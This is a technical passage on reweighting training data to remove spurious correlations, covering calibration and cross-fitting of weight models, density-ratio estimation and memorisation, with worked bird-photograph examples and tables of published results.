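Here σ² is the noise variance, d the number of features and δ the difference between the intercepts. Take a group that makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target, with 99 features and with σ² and δ both equal to 1. With 1,000 examples, p* is 29%, so the group's weight should be 2.9 instead of 5. With 10,000 examples, the weight should be 4.6. The formula is an approximation for large n. Shrinking the weights leaves part of the spurious correlation in the weighted data, and the formula assumes that the target is known, so someone who expects the correlation to reverse should shrink the weights less than the formula suggests.

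Counting fails when almost every value of z is unique, as with the borders of the bird photographs. Each border occurs once, with one label, so n_z and n_yz are both 1 and the estimate of p(y|z) is 1. Every photograph gets a weight of 0.5, which is the same as no reweighting. Smoothing with k = 2 changes every weight to 0.75, so the weights are still equal. Puli and colleagues note that methods that minimise the loss on the worst group have the same problem, because their groups shrink to single examples.

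### Training a classifier for p(y|z)

The way out is to let similar borders share information. In NuRD, the weight model is a classifier that receives only the nuisance and predicts the label. The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate p(y) from the label frequencies.
2. Fit the weight model by maximising the sum of log p̂(y|z) over training examples, which is the same as minimising log loss.
3. Give each example the weight p̂(y)/p̂(y|z), using a model that did not train on that example.

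Log loss suits this purpose because its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. If the true probability of a label is π and the model outputs s, the expected loss is −π log s − (1 − π) log(1 − s). Its derivative with respect to s, −π/s + (1 − π)/(1 − s), is zero only at s = π. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the output falls.

This method needs only standard software and works with any nuisance that a classifier can take as input, including images and text. The weight model can also be small. Puli and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 16 units for a simulated single-number nuisance. But the method divides by the model's output, so errors in small probabilities cause large errors in the weights.

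### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

The table shows how an error of 0.05 in p(y|z) changes the weight when p(y) = 0.5.

| True p(y\|z) | True weight | Weight if the estimate is 0.05 too high | Weight if the estimate is 0.05 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.526 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.909 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.33 | 10 |

The error changes the weight by about 6% when p(y|z) is 0.9, but an underestimate of the same size doubles the weight when p(y|z) is 0.1. In general, a small error e in the probability changes the weight by about p(y) · e/p(y|z)², which is 81 times as large at 0.1 as at 0.9.

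With two labels, these errors come in pairs, because a model that gives 0.95 to one label gives 0.05 to the other. Suppose the weight model recognises the background perfectly but assigns the wrong probability to the bird that usually appears with it, whose true probability is 0.9.

| Probability given to the usual bird | Accuracy of the weight model | Weights (usual, unusual) | Background matches the bird in the weighted data |
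|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 90% | 0.588, 3.33 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.556, 5 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.526, 10 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.505, 50 | 8% |

All four models are equally accurate, but only one produces balanced data. The overconfident models overcorrect, and the one that outputs 0.99 produces weighted data with a spurious correlation about as strong as the original, in the opposite direction. This overconfidence is hard to detect from log loss, which is 0.325 for the correct model and 0.346 for the one that outputs 0.95, although the latter doubles the weights that matter most. Memorising the labels of individual examples causes a different problem.

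Standard measures of calibration can miss the problem too, because they average the squared difference (γ − s)² between the model's output s and γ, the actual frequency of the label among examples with that output. In *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, Van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024) propose averaging (γ/s − 1)² instead. If the model outputs 0.95 where the frequency is 0.9, the standard measure is 0.0025 and theirs is 0.003. If it outputs 0.05 where the frequency is 0.1, the standard measure is still 0.0025, but theirs is 1.

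Calibration is not sufficient, however. A weight model that ignores the background and always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives every photograph a weight of 1. Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation*, make this precise by splitting the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities into two parts:

- The calibration error is the average of (γ − s)².
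- The remaining error is the variance of the true probability among examples that share an output. It measures how much relevant information the model has failed to use.

The constant model has zero calibration error and a remaining error of 0.16. The model that outputs 0.95 and 0.05 has a calibration error of 0.0025 and zero remaining error. Adjusting the outputs afterwards can remove only the calibration error, so the weight model must first separate the backgrounds well. Calibration can then correct its probabilities.

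### Correcting the probabilities

Deep networks tend to be overconfident, and Puli and colleagues warn that this makes it important to calibrate the weight model. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logit, log(s/(1 − s)), by a constant T chosen to minimise log loss on examples that the model did not train on. If the model outputs 0.95 where the true frequency is 0.9, the right value is T = log 19/log 9 = 1.34. The same T turns an output of 0.01 into 0.031, which reduces the weight from 50 to 16. A small calibration set is enough to fit one constant, but temperature scaling can't correct a model that is overconfident about one label and underconfident about the other. Platt scaling also fits an intercept, so it can shift the logit as well as rescale it.

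Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, replaces the outputs with the non-decreasing step function that best fits the observed labels in squared error. Suppose that 12 of 100 photographs with an output of 0.02 for "waterbird" show waterbirds, but only 8 of 100 with an output of 0.05 do. Because the frequency falls as the output rises, the procedure pools the two sets and assigns 20/200 = 0.1 to both. A waterbird in either set then gets a weight of 5, instead of the 25 or 10 that the raw outputs would give.

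The weights again come from counting, with blocks of similar outputs as the cells. The 20 waterbirds in the block have a total weight of 20 × 5 = 100, and the 180 landbirds have 180 × 0.556 = 100. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this balance holds exactly within every block. They also show that their measure of calibration error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), regardless of the number of covariates, provided that no true probability is too close to zero and some technical conditions hold.

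A block at either end may contain only one label, which gives the other label a probability of zero and an infinite weight. This is harmless in the data used for the fit, because no example in the block has the missing label. But when the fitted function is applied to new examples, one that falls in the block can have that label, so van der Laan and colleagues set a minimum probability equal to the smallest value assigned to any example that has the label.

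The best evidence for these corrections comes from causal inference, where the probability of treatment given a patient's condition (the propensity score) takes the place of p(y|z). Klaassen and colleagues simulated four datasets with a known treatment effect and estimated the effect by inverse probability weighting. The first three datasets had 2,000 observations each, and the last had 4,000. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimates. "Clipped" means Klaassen and colleagues forced the probabilities to lie between 0.01 and 0.99.

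| Simulated data | Boosted trees, raw | Boosted trees, clipped | Boosted trees, isotonic | Logistic regression, raw | Logistic regression, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 covariates | 1.77 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Nonlinear, with overlap problems | 2.98 | 2.74 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Nonlinear | 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10% treated | 8.45 | 6.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

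Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, tended to be overconfident, and calibration reduced their error by a factor of 5 to 77. Clipping helped far less because it changes only the most extreme probabilities. Logistic regression gained little from calibration because it was usually well calibrated already. Its raw weights also did better than those of the more flexible trees on all four datasets.

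More flexible calibration isn't always better. Van der Laan and colleagues compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling in four simulated settings where some patients were very unlikely to receive one of the treatments. The table shows the average error (bias) of the estimated effect and then its root-mean-square error. Their estimator also used a model of the outcome, which makes it less sensitive to bad weights.

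| Setting | Raw probabilities | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.088, 0.10 | 0.045, 0.072 |
| 20 | 0.17, 0.22 | 0.087, 0.14 | 0.035, 0.18 |
| 22 | 0.21, 0.22 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.097, 0.12 |
| 24 | 0.22, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.17 | 0.068, 0.22 |

Isotonic regression had the lowest bias in all four settings, but in two of them its estimates varied so much between samples that Platt scaling had the lower overall error. Klaassen and colleagues also found isotonic regression unstable on small calibration sets. With a few hundred examples, a calibration method with only one or two fitted constants is therefore safer. Neither group tested classifiers trained on weighted images, but computing those weights also involves dividing by a small probability.

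Puli and colleagues also suggest ensembling, which means training several weight models from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities. If the models are overconfident in different directions, the average is less extreme. The probabilities should be averaged before the division. If two models output 0.05 and 0.15, their average is 0.1 and the weight is 5, while averaging their separate weights gives 6.7. Ensembling cannot remove an error that all the models share, so the averaged probabilities may still need calibration.

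### Estimating the ratio directly

The alternative is to estimate the whole weight, p(y)p(z)/p(y, z), instead of p(y|z), by treating it as a ratio between two distributions of label-nuisance pairs. The training pairs are a sample from the denominator. Shuffling the labels among the examples breaks their link with the nuisance and gives a sample from the numerator.

Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019), in *Permutation Weighting*, train a classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs from real ones. If there are equally many of each, the correct probability that a pair is shuffled is

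c = p(y)p(z) / [p(y)p(z) + p(y, z)]

and the odds c/(1 − c) equal the weight. Among the birds, there are 50 real pairs of a landbird with water, and a shuffle produces about 250. The classifier should therefore output 250/300 = 0.833, which gives odds of 5. Because a single shuffle is balanced only on average, Arbour and colleagues repeat the procedure with several shuffles and average the weights.

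The main advantage is that the task is always to tell two classes apart, even if the label is continuous, such as a patient's age. There is no need to model the full distribution of age given the nuisance. Arbour and colleagues also prove that a lower classification error means better balance, so cross-validation can guide the choice of model. The advantage is smaller when the label has only two values, because estimating p(y|z) is then already a two-class problem. Calibration still matters, because raising the classifier's output from 0.980 to 0.990 doubles the weight from about 50 to about 100.

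One can also fit the ratio without a classifier, by minimising a Bregman divergence. Let r be the model's ratio, r* the true one and f a convex function. The divergence is the gap between f(r*) and the height at r* of the tangent line to f drawn at r:

f(r*) − f(r) − f′(r)(r* − r)

For a strictly convex f, this gap is zero only when r = r*. The true ratio is unknown, but averaging over the real pairs solves the problem. Writing E_p for an average over real pairs and E_q for one over shuffled pairs, E_p[r* · f′(r)] = E_q[f′(r)], because multiplying by r* turns the first distribution into the second. The only other term containing r* does not depend on the model, which leaves

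E_p[f′(r) · r − f(r)] − E_q[f′(r)]

Both averages are easy to estimate. Kato and Teshima (2021), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, list the methods that different choices of f produce. The choice f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives the least-squares objective, which is, up to a constant,

J(r) = ½ · E_p[r²] − E_q[r]

Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the average squared error of the weights, ½ · E_p[(r − r*)²]. In the bird example, let u be the weight of photographs whose background matches and v the weight of the others. The objective is ½(0.9u² + 0.1v²) − (0.5u + 0.5v). Setting its derivatives to zero gives u = 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and v = 0.5/0.1 = 5, the same weights that counting gives.

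Another choice of f, t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t), gives the logistic classifier. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression* (Hines and Miles, 2025) puts these methods and a third, Riesz regression from causal inference, into one framework. The methods therefore differ mainly in which errors they penalise most. In the bird example, using a weight of 10 where 5 is correct raises the log loss of the weight model by only 6%. The same mistake raises the least-squares objective from −1.39 to −0.14, losing 90% of the improvement over a ratio of zero.

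According to *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024), the usual logistic loss favours accuracy on small ratios over large ones. This matters because reweighting depends on the large weights. New losses designed to favour large ratios did better on average across 484 tasks that used the ratios to help choose settings for methods that adapt a model to new data.

*α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation* (Kitazawa, 2024) found that a new loss was no more accurate than a standard one, and that the error of both grew sharply as the two distributions became more different. For reweighting, this means that weight estimates will be poor under any loss when the nuisance predicts the label very well. The least-squares objective has no lower bound on a finite sample, which makes flexible networks prone to overfitting.

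Direct estimation also did not clearly outperform inverted probabilities in van der Laan and colleagues' experiments. They fitted boosted trees with a least-squares objective of this kind. In the four difficult settings, the root-mean-square error was slightly higher than with raw inverted probabilities in two (0.19 against 0.18, and 0.24 against 0.22) and lower in the other two (0.14 against 0.22, and 0.22 against 0.25). Direct estimation generally did best where both treatments were reasonably likely for everyone. A calibrated model of p(y|z) is therefore a sensible default for a label with few values, and direct estimation is most attractive when the label is continuous.

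### Restoring the label frequencies and the scale

Unlike exact weights, estimated weights generally don't preserve the label frequencies or average to one. Suppose the weight model is correct for land backgrounds but overconfident for water, where it outputs 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Waterbirds then have a total weight of 487 and landbirds 750, so waterbirds make up 39% of the weighted data instead of 50%. A predictor trained on these data would learn that waterbirds are less common than landbirds.

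Puli and colleagues correct this with a second weighting, which multiplies each example's weight by p(y)/p̂_w(y), where p̂_w(y) is the label's share of the total weight. In the example, the factor is 0.5/0.394 = 1.27 for waterbirds and 0.5/0.606 = 0.82 for landbirds. The weights in the last column of the table are also rescaled to sum to 1,000.

| Cell | Photographs | Weighted count, first weights | Weighted count, corrected and rescaled |
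|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 237 | 243 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 250 | 257 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 500 | 333 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 250 | 167 |

Each kind of bird now has a total weight of 500, but two thirds of the landbirds' weight is still on water backgrounds. The second weighting multiplies all the weights for a label by the same factor, so it cannot change how that label's weight is divided among backgrounds. Correct label frequencies are therefore not evidence that the weights have removed the spurious correlation.

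Rescaling the weights matters when they are used in an average. One can divide the weighted sum of losses by the number of examples or by the sum of the weights. The second option, known as the Hájek estimator, introduces a small bias that disappears quickly as the sample grows, but Arbour and colleagues note that it reduces the variance. In training, multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change which predictor minimises the weighted loss, but it changes the size of the gradient steps and the strength of the loss relative to any penalty. Fixing the average weight at one keeps both comparable between runs.

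The scaling factor should be computed from the whole training set, not from each small batch the network trains on. Dividing by the sum of the weights within a batch would make each example's influence depend on which other examples are in that batch. Mismatched birds should all count equally, but one would have 50% of the weight (5 out of 10) if it were the only one in a batch of ten photographs, and 26% (5 out of 18.9) if it were one of three.

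## How a weight model that memorises undoes the reweighting

The weight model trains on the same photographs it will be used to weight. If it is flexible enough, it can memorise each photograph's label instead of learning how often each kind of bird appears on each background. In the extreme case, this memorisation cancels the reweighting completely.

### Full memorisation

Puli and colleagues describe the extreme case in the appendix to their 2021 paper:

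1. The log loss on a training example is −log p̂(y|z), which is zero only if the model gives the observed label a probability of 1. A network with zero training loss therefore has p̂(y|z) = 1 for every training example.
2. Every weight is then p(y)/1 = p(y).
3. The weighted distribution is p(y) · p(y, z, x) = p(y)² · p(z|y) · p(x|y, z).

The factor p(z|y), which carries the spurious correlation, does not change. In the running example every photograph gets a weight of 0.5, as it does when we count unique borders. The match is still 90%, and training on these data is ERM.

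The appendix gives the result as proportional to p(z|y) · p(x|y, z), but that holds only when all labels are equally common. Otherwise each label's share becomes proportional to p(y)². If 20% of the birds were waterbirds, each waterbird would have weight 0.2 and each landbird 0.8, and waterbirds would make up 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64) = 5.9% of the weighted data. The second weighting, which restores the label frequencies, brings this back to 20% by making all the weights equal, so training reduces to ERM.

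### Why the nuisance has to be nearly unique

A model whose only input is the recorded background cannot memorise individual labels. The 450 waterbirds and 50 landbirds on water all have the same input, so the model gives them the same output, and the log loss is lowest when that output is a 0.9 probability of "waterbird". The model's average loss cannot fall below 0.325, however long it trains.

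Image borders remove this limit because each one occurs only once. Each border that Puli and colleagues used for bird photographs contains 11,760 pixels, or 35,280 colour values, and there were 3,510 training photographs. A linear model with more inputs than examples can usually fit any set of labels, so a weight model doesn't need to be a deep network to memorise these borders.

For the cases in between, suppose m photographs share each nuisance value and the weight model outputs the label frequencies among them. If a nuisance value has at least one mismatched photograph, these frequencies give its mismatched photographs the right total weight, 0.5m. If it has none, which happens with probability 0.9^m, that total is zero. The average total per nuisance value is therefore 0.5m · (1 − 0.9^m) for mismatched photographs and 0.5m · (1 − 0.1^m) for matched ones. The table shows the effect in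 a large dataset.

| Photographs per nuisance value | Average weight, matched | Average weight, mismatched | Background matches the bird in the weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.05 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 3.26 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 4.39 | 53% |
| 500 | 0.56 | 5.00 | 50% |

Real borders don't come in sets of identical copies, but a network that relies on only a few close neighbours of each border will have much the same problem.

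### Partial memorisation

Networks often do not reach zero training loss. Suppose the weight model gives the observed label a probability of 0.95 on matched photographs and 0.40 on mismatched ones, instead of the correct 0.9 and 0.1.

| Weight model | Weight, matched | Weight, mismatched | Total weight, matched | Total weight, mismatched | Match in the weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.556 | 5 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
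| Partly memorised | 0.526 | 1.25 | 474 | 125 | 79% |
| Fully memorised | 0.5 | 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

A fall from 90% to 79% can leave the predictor's decisions unchanged. In the earlier example with half-hidden birds, shape gives odds of 3 to 1. The background now gives odds of 474 to 125, or 3.8 to 1, so the best predictor for the weighted data still follows the background whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy is still 10% on the collection where the background matches 10% of the time. Its log loss there improves from 1.70 to 1.14, which is worse than the 0.69 from ignoring the picture.

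The overconfident models discussed earlier overcorrect, but a model that has partly memorised the exceptions undercorrects. One network can do both, undercorrecting for exceptions it trained on by giving them a probability of 0.40 and overcorrecting for those it did not train on by giving them 0.05.

Calibrating on held-out photographs therefore doesn't solve the problem. The right temperature for this network is still 1.34, which changes the probabilities on the training photographs from 0.95 to 0.90 and from 0.40 to 0.42. The weights become 0.556 and 1.18, and the match in the weighted data rises slightly, to 81%. Checking calibration on the training photographs doesn't help either, because a fully memorising model gives every observed label there a probability of 1 and is always right, so it is perfectly calibrated.

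### Low training loss and the rare examples

If the border reveals the background and nothing else about the bird, no weight model can have an expected log loss below 0.325 on new photographs. The partly memorised model has a training loss of 0.14, and the fully memorised one has zero. A training loss well below the loss on new photographs means the model has learned something about individual examples, which makes their weights wrong. Training accuracy may not reveal the problem, because the partly memorised model still gives the exceptions' labels a probability below 0.5, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as a correct model's.

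If the weight model fully memorises instead of learning the correct probabilities, a mismatched photograph's weight falls by 90%, from 5 to 0.5, while a matched photograph's weight falls by only 10%, from 0.556 to 0.5.

Training can also reduce the loss most on the mismatched photographs. They are 10% of the data but account for 71% of the training loss of a model with the correct probabilities. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the logit has size 1 − p̂(y|z), which is 0.9 for a mismatched photograph and 0.1 for a matched one. Once a network has learned the background, it can therefore reduce the loss further mainly by memorising the mismatched photographs.

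Ordinary classifiers also tend to memorise exceptions, as Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues report in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024). *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training performance on minority examples but hardly matter for the majority. Accuracy on minority examples is then high in training and poor in testing. Both papers study models that predict the label from the whole input, and the final predictor can fail in this way too. But a weight model is also a classifier, and training pushes it to memorise exceptions in the same way.

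### Train-loss hacking in direct ratio estimation

Estimating the weight directly, as a ratio between shuffled and real label-nuisance pairs, doesn't avoid the problem. Kato and Teshima call this version of it train-loss hacking. The least-squares objective is J(r) = ½ · E_p[r²] − E_q[r], where E_p averages over real pairs and E_q over shuffled ones. In the full distributions, every pair that occurs in the second average also occurs in the first, where the squared term keeps r from growing without limit. In a finite sample with unique borders, this protection disappears:

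1. Shuffling the labels gives about half of the borders the wrong label. The border of a waterbird photograph paired with "landbird", for example, occurs only in the shuffled sample.
2. The value of r for that pair enters the objective only through −E_q[r], so increasing it always lowers the objective.
3. A flexible network can increase r there without increasing it for the real pairs, so the objective can fall towards minus infinity. The correct weights give J = −1.39. Setting r to 10 for all the wrongly labelled pairs already gives about −5, and setting it to 100 gives about −50.
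4. The weights themselves come from the real pairs. Averaged over many shuffles, a border keeps its own label half of the time, so the contribution of a real pair is proportional to ½r² − ½r. This is lowest at r = 0.5.

Every photograph gets a weight of 0.5, the same as a classifier that memorises would give it. In general the weight is p(y), so the two methods fail in the same way when the nuisance is unique to each example.

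Kato and Teshima demonstrated train-loss hacking on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They estimated the ratio between the distribution of vehicle images and that of a mixture of vehicles and animals, using 1,000 training images from each. The true ratio never exceeds 2. When they used the estimated ratio to pick out vehicles among 10,000 test images, the uncorrected networks did worse than the corrected ones in all cases. Capping the output at 3 did not solve the problem, because a capped network can still output 3 for every training image in the vehicle sample and 0 for every one in the mixture sample.

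Their remedy, the non-negative correction, needs a rough upper bound on the true ratio. They choose a constant C smaller than one divided by that bound. For the birds, the largest weight is 5, so C must be below 0.2. They then regroup the objective:

J(r) = {½ · E_p[r²] − (C/2) · E_q[r²]} − E_q[r − (C/2) · r²]

With the full distributions, the part in braces cannot be negative, because p is at least C times q everywhere. A negative value in a finite sample suggests that the network is fitting the two samples separately, so the correction replaces it with zero. Once that part reaches zero, lowering r further on the real pairs no longer reduces the objective. The last term is lowest at r = 1/C, so the objective can no longer fall without limit. For practical use, Kato and Teshima recommend going further, with gradient steps that push the part in braces back up whenever it is negative.

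Memorisation can still minimise the corrected objective, however. If the two samples share no points, a network that outputs 1/C on one and 0 on the other reaches the minimum, −1/(2C). The correction therefore has to work by changing how training proceeds.

Kato and Teshima also tested it on data for which they knew the true ratio. They drew 1,000 examples from each of two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in a single dimension, and varied the number of irrelevant dimensions. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratio over 50 trials. The last two columns show the error for the best and worst of nine values of the constant.

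| Dimensions | Kernel model | Network, uncorrected | Network, corrected, best constant | Network, corrected, worst constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 2.69 | 1.27 | 3.10 |
| 50 | 1.79 | 8.72 | 1.61 | 8.80 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 4.85 | 1.63 | 11.56 |

A model that outputs 1 for every example, which is the same as not reweighting, would have an average error of about 1.72 over the denominator distribution, because the variance of the true ratio is e − 1. With 50 or more dimensions, the correction prevents very large errors but recovers little of the ratio.

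The constant matters, and Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, suggest choosing it by evaluating the uncorrected objective on validation data. This is reasonable because the network has not trained on those data and so cannot have memorised them.

### Later loss functions

Both terms of Kitazawa's loss are non-negative when its parameter α lies between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot fall below zero. In tests on 100 simulated datasets, training losses diverged to minus infinity for α = −2 and α = 3 but converged for α = 0.5. Kitazawa concludes that this choice of α avoids train-loss hacking. It does prevent the divergence, but Kato and Teshima point out that a bounded loss can still decrease as the ratios become extreme. The logistic loss is also bounded, and a network can approach its minimum by sending r to infinity on the numerator sample.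 Kitazawa's loss has the same problem if the samples don't overlap, since it approaches zero as r goes to infinity on one sample and to zero on the other.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines two safeguards. The first estimates a relative ratio, q/(αq + (1 − α)p), which cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the birds' weights of 0.556 and 5 would become 0.58 and 3.6, which are more stable but correct less of the dependence. The second replaces a loss z with |z − k| + k, so when the loss falls below the chosen floor k, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up. The relative ratio alone does not prevent memorisation. With unique borders and balanced labels, a network that memorises still gives every real pair the same value, 0.5/0.95 = 0.53.

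Another recent proposal, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), penalises the average squared weight. The penalty discourages very large weights, which makes weighted averages less noisy, but memorisation makes the important weights too small. For the birds, the average squared weight is 2.78 with the correct weights and 0.25 after full memorisation, so this penalty would favour the model that has memorised.

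### Smaller models, weight decay and early stopping

A less flexible weight model has less capacity to memorise. The clearest evidence comes from causal inference. In *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW*, Karim and Fu (2026) simulated 2,500 datasets of 3,000 people each. They estimated the effect of a treatment using a model of the outcome and a model of who receives the treatment. The second model plays the role of the weight model. They then checked how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

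Methods that fitted the treatment model to the same people it was used on had interval coverage of about 93% with simple models, such as logistic regression. With a random forest, their coverage was only 12% to 48%, even though Karim and Fu had limited the estimated probabilities to between 0.025 and 0.975. When the forest made predictions only for people outside its training data, coverage was 91% to 100%, though some of the intervals were too wide.

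Simple models are therefore a good choice when the nuisance is simple. A border is harder, because even a linear model on its raw pixels can memorise the training data, and a model with far fewer inputs may fail to recognise the background. A compromise is to use a flexible model but limit its overall complexity. *Nonparametric inverse probability weighted estimators based on the highly adaptive lasso* (2020) does this by bounding how much the fitted function can vary. It presents prediction on held-out data mainly as a way to improve results in finite samples.

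Weight decay also limits complexity, by penalising large parameters. Puli and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 for the weight model in their bird and X-ray experiments, but always together with cross-fitting, so their results don't show how well weight decay works alone.

A small model illustrates its limits. Suppose each border contains a background feature b, which is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a speck that appears in no other photograph. The weight model's logit for "waterbird" is s · b plus a separate term a_i for the speck in photograph i. Weight decay adds (λ/2) · (s² + the sum of all a_i²) to the total training loss. Setting the derivative for each speck to zero gives

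λ · |a_i| = 1 − p̂(observed label)

The mismatched photographs therefore get the largest speck terms. The table gives the solution for the 1,000 photographs, with the value for matched photographs first in each pair.

| λ | Probability of the observed label | Weights | Match in the weighted data | Log loss on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.76 | 86% | 0.340 |
| 1 | 0.91, 0.20 | 0.55, 2.5 | 66% | 0.325 |
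| 10 | 0.88, 0.13 | 0.57, 3.9 | 57% | 0.327 |
| 100 | 0.78, 0.23 | 0.64, 2.2 | 72% | 0.378 |

The model memorises the specks when the decay is weak. Strong decay reduces this memorisation but also shrinks s, so the model underestimates how well the background predicts the bird. No value of λ gets the match below about 56%.

Early stopping ends training before the network memorises. It works well in this small model, where stopping once s is about right leaves the weights nearly correct. If all parameters start at zero, the first gradient step changes s 800 times as much as any speck term a_i, because every photograph contributes to the gradient for s and only one contributes to the gradient for each a_i. In real borders, however, some pixel patterns occur in hundreds of photographs and others in five or ten, so the network may start to memorise some photographs before it has finished learning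 the background.

The loss on held-out photographs is a poor guide to the weights, although minimising it is the usual way to decide when to stop training or how much weight decay to use. In the table, the loss is lowest at λ = 1, where the match in the weighted data is 66%, and only 0.002 higher at λ = 10, where the match is 57%.

The model with λ = 1 is almost exactly right about new photographs. Their specks have no effect on its output, so it assigns the usual bird a probability of 0.90, which gives the correct weights of 0.556 and 5. Its weights are wrong only for the photographs it trained on. Puli and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting, where the weights for each part of the data come from a model trained on the rest.

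## Cross-fitting the weights

Cross-fitting does not stop the weight models from memorising their own training examples, but those examples get their weights from other models.

### The procedure

In their 2021 paper, Puli and colleagues estimate the weights as follows:

1. Estimate p(y) from the label frequencies in the whole training set.
2. Split the training set into K equal parts, called folds.
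3. Set one fold aside, initialise a new weight model, and train it on the other K − 1 folds to predict the label from the nuisance. Any validation data also come from those folds.
4. Apply this model to the fold that was set aside, and give each photograph there the weight p̂(y)/p̂(y|z).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other fold, starting with a new model each time.
6. Pool the folds, so that every photograph has one weight, and apply the second weighting that restores the label frequencies.

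The predictor then trains on all the photographs. With 1,000 photographs and five folds, each weight model trains on 800 and supplies weights for 200. Step 5 needs a new model each time because a model that kept its parameters from the previous round would already have trained on the photographs it was about to weight.

The small model from the previous section shows the effect. Each border in it contains a background feature and a unique speck. A held-out photograph's speck does not occur in the other folds, so the model's prediction depends only on the background. The table compares the two ways of computing the weights at different amounts of weight decay, λ. It assumes five folds, each with the same 90 to 10 split between matched and mismatched photographs.

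| λ | Match in the weighted data, without cross-fitting | Match in the weighted data, with cross-fitting | Log loss on held-out photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 13% | 0.428 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 35% | 0.340 |
| 1 | 66% | 50% | 0.325 |
| 10 | 57% | 56% | 0.328 |
| 100 | 72% | 74% | 0.392 |

Cross-fitting balances the data at λ = 1. It also makes the held-out log loss a better guide for choosing λ, because the loss is now lowest where the match is 50%. The loss is still an imprecise guide, since it is only 0.003 higher at λ = 10.

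When the models are trained with strong weight decay, cross-fitting makes little difference, because they underestimate how well the background predicts the bird on every photograph. With weak decay, cross-fitting replaces one large error with another, as the weights go from leaving the spurious correlation in place to reversing it.

### Overconfident predictions on held-out photographs

The reversal happens because cross-fitting only ensures that the weight model treats the held-out fold as new data. Once the other folds are fixed, the estimated weight ŵ(y, z) is a fixed function, and the weighted fold is a sample from a distribution proportional to

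ŵ(y, z) · p(x, y, z)

The reweighted distribution is the nuisance-randomised distribution only if ŵ is correct. If the weight model predicts poorly on new photographs, the cross-fitted weights are also poor.

A network trained until its loss is close to zero is often overconfident on new photographs. Suppose it always gives a probability of 0.99 to the bird that usually appears on the background. The weights are then 0.505 and 50, as in the earlier calibration example, and the match falls from 90% to about 8%. If the network had memorised the photographs before it was used to weight them, the match would have stayed at 90%.

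Overcorrection can be worse than undercorrection. Memorisation can at most cancel the reweighting, which leaves ordinary training, but out-of-fold weights have no upper limit. If the network gives a mismatched photograph's label a probability of 0.001, that photograph gets a weight of 500, more than the combined weight of all 900 matched photographs.

Overcorrection can also improve test results. When the background matches the bird in only 8% of the weighted data, it gives odds of 11 to 1 against the matching bird. The shape of a half-hidden bird gives odds of only 3 to 1, so the best predictor for the weighted data always chooses the opposite of what the background indicates. On these birds, it is 10% accurate on the training distribution and 90% accurate on the collection where the background matches 10% of the time. If tested only on the second collection, it would appear better than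 the predictor that uses only shape, which is 75% accurate on both.

Puli and colleagues test on data with the relation reversed, but they also report accuracy on the training distribution. For the bird photographs, NuRD's accuracy was 85% on the training distribution and 83% on the reversed one, which gives no sign of strong overcorrection. (The independence penalty may have helped.)

Calibration is more useful after cross-fitting than before it. In the previous section, it barely improved the weights because the network behaved differently on the photographs it had trained on. Out-of-fold predictions are made on new photographs, so a correction that works on other held-out data also works on them. For the network that outputs 0.99, a temperature of 2.09 brings the output back to the correct 0.9.

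### Choosing the folds

Puli and colleagues used five folds in all four of their experiments. Each weight model trains on half of the data with two folds, 80% with five, and 90% with ten. With K folds, training all the weight models takes roughly K − 1 times as much compute as training a single model on all the data, so ten folds take more than twice as much compute as five and give each model only an eighth more data.

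Training the weight models may take only a small part of the total computation. In the bird experiment, each of the five weight models trained for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. The second stage ran for 5 epochs, but each update of the predictor required 16 updates of an auxiliary network that estimates the independence penalty, so this stage probably took more computation than the five weight models combined.

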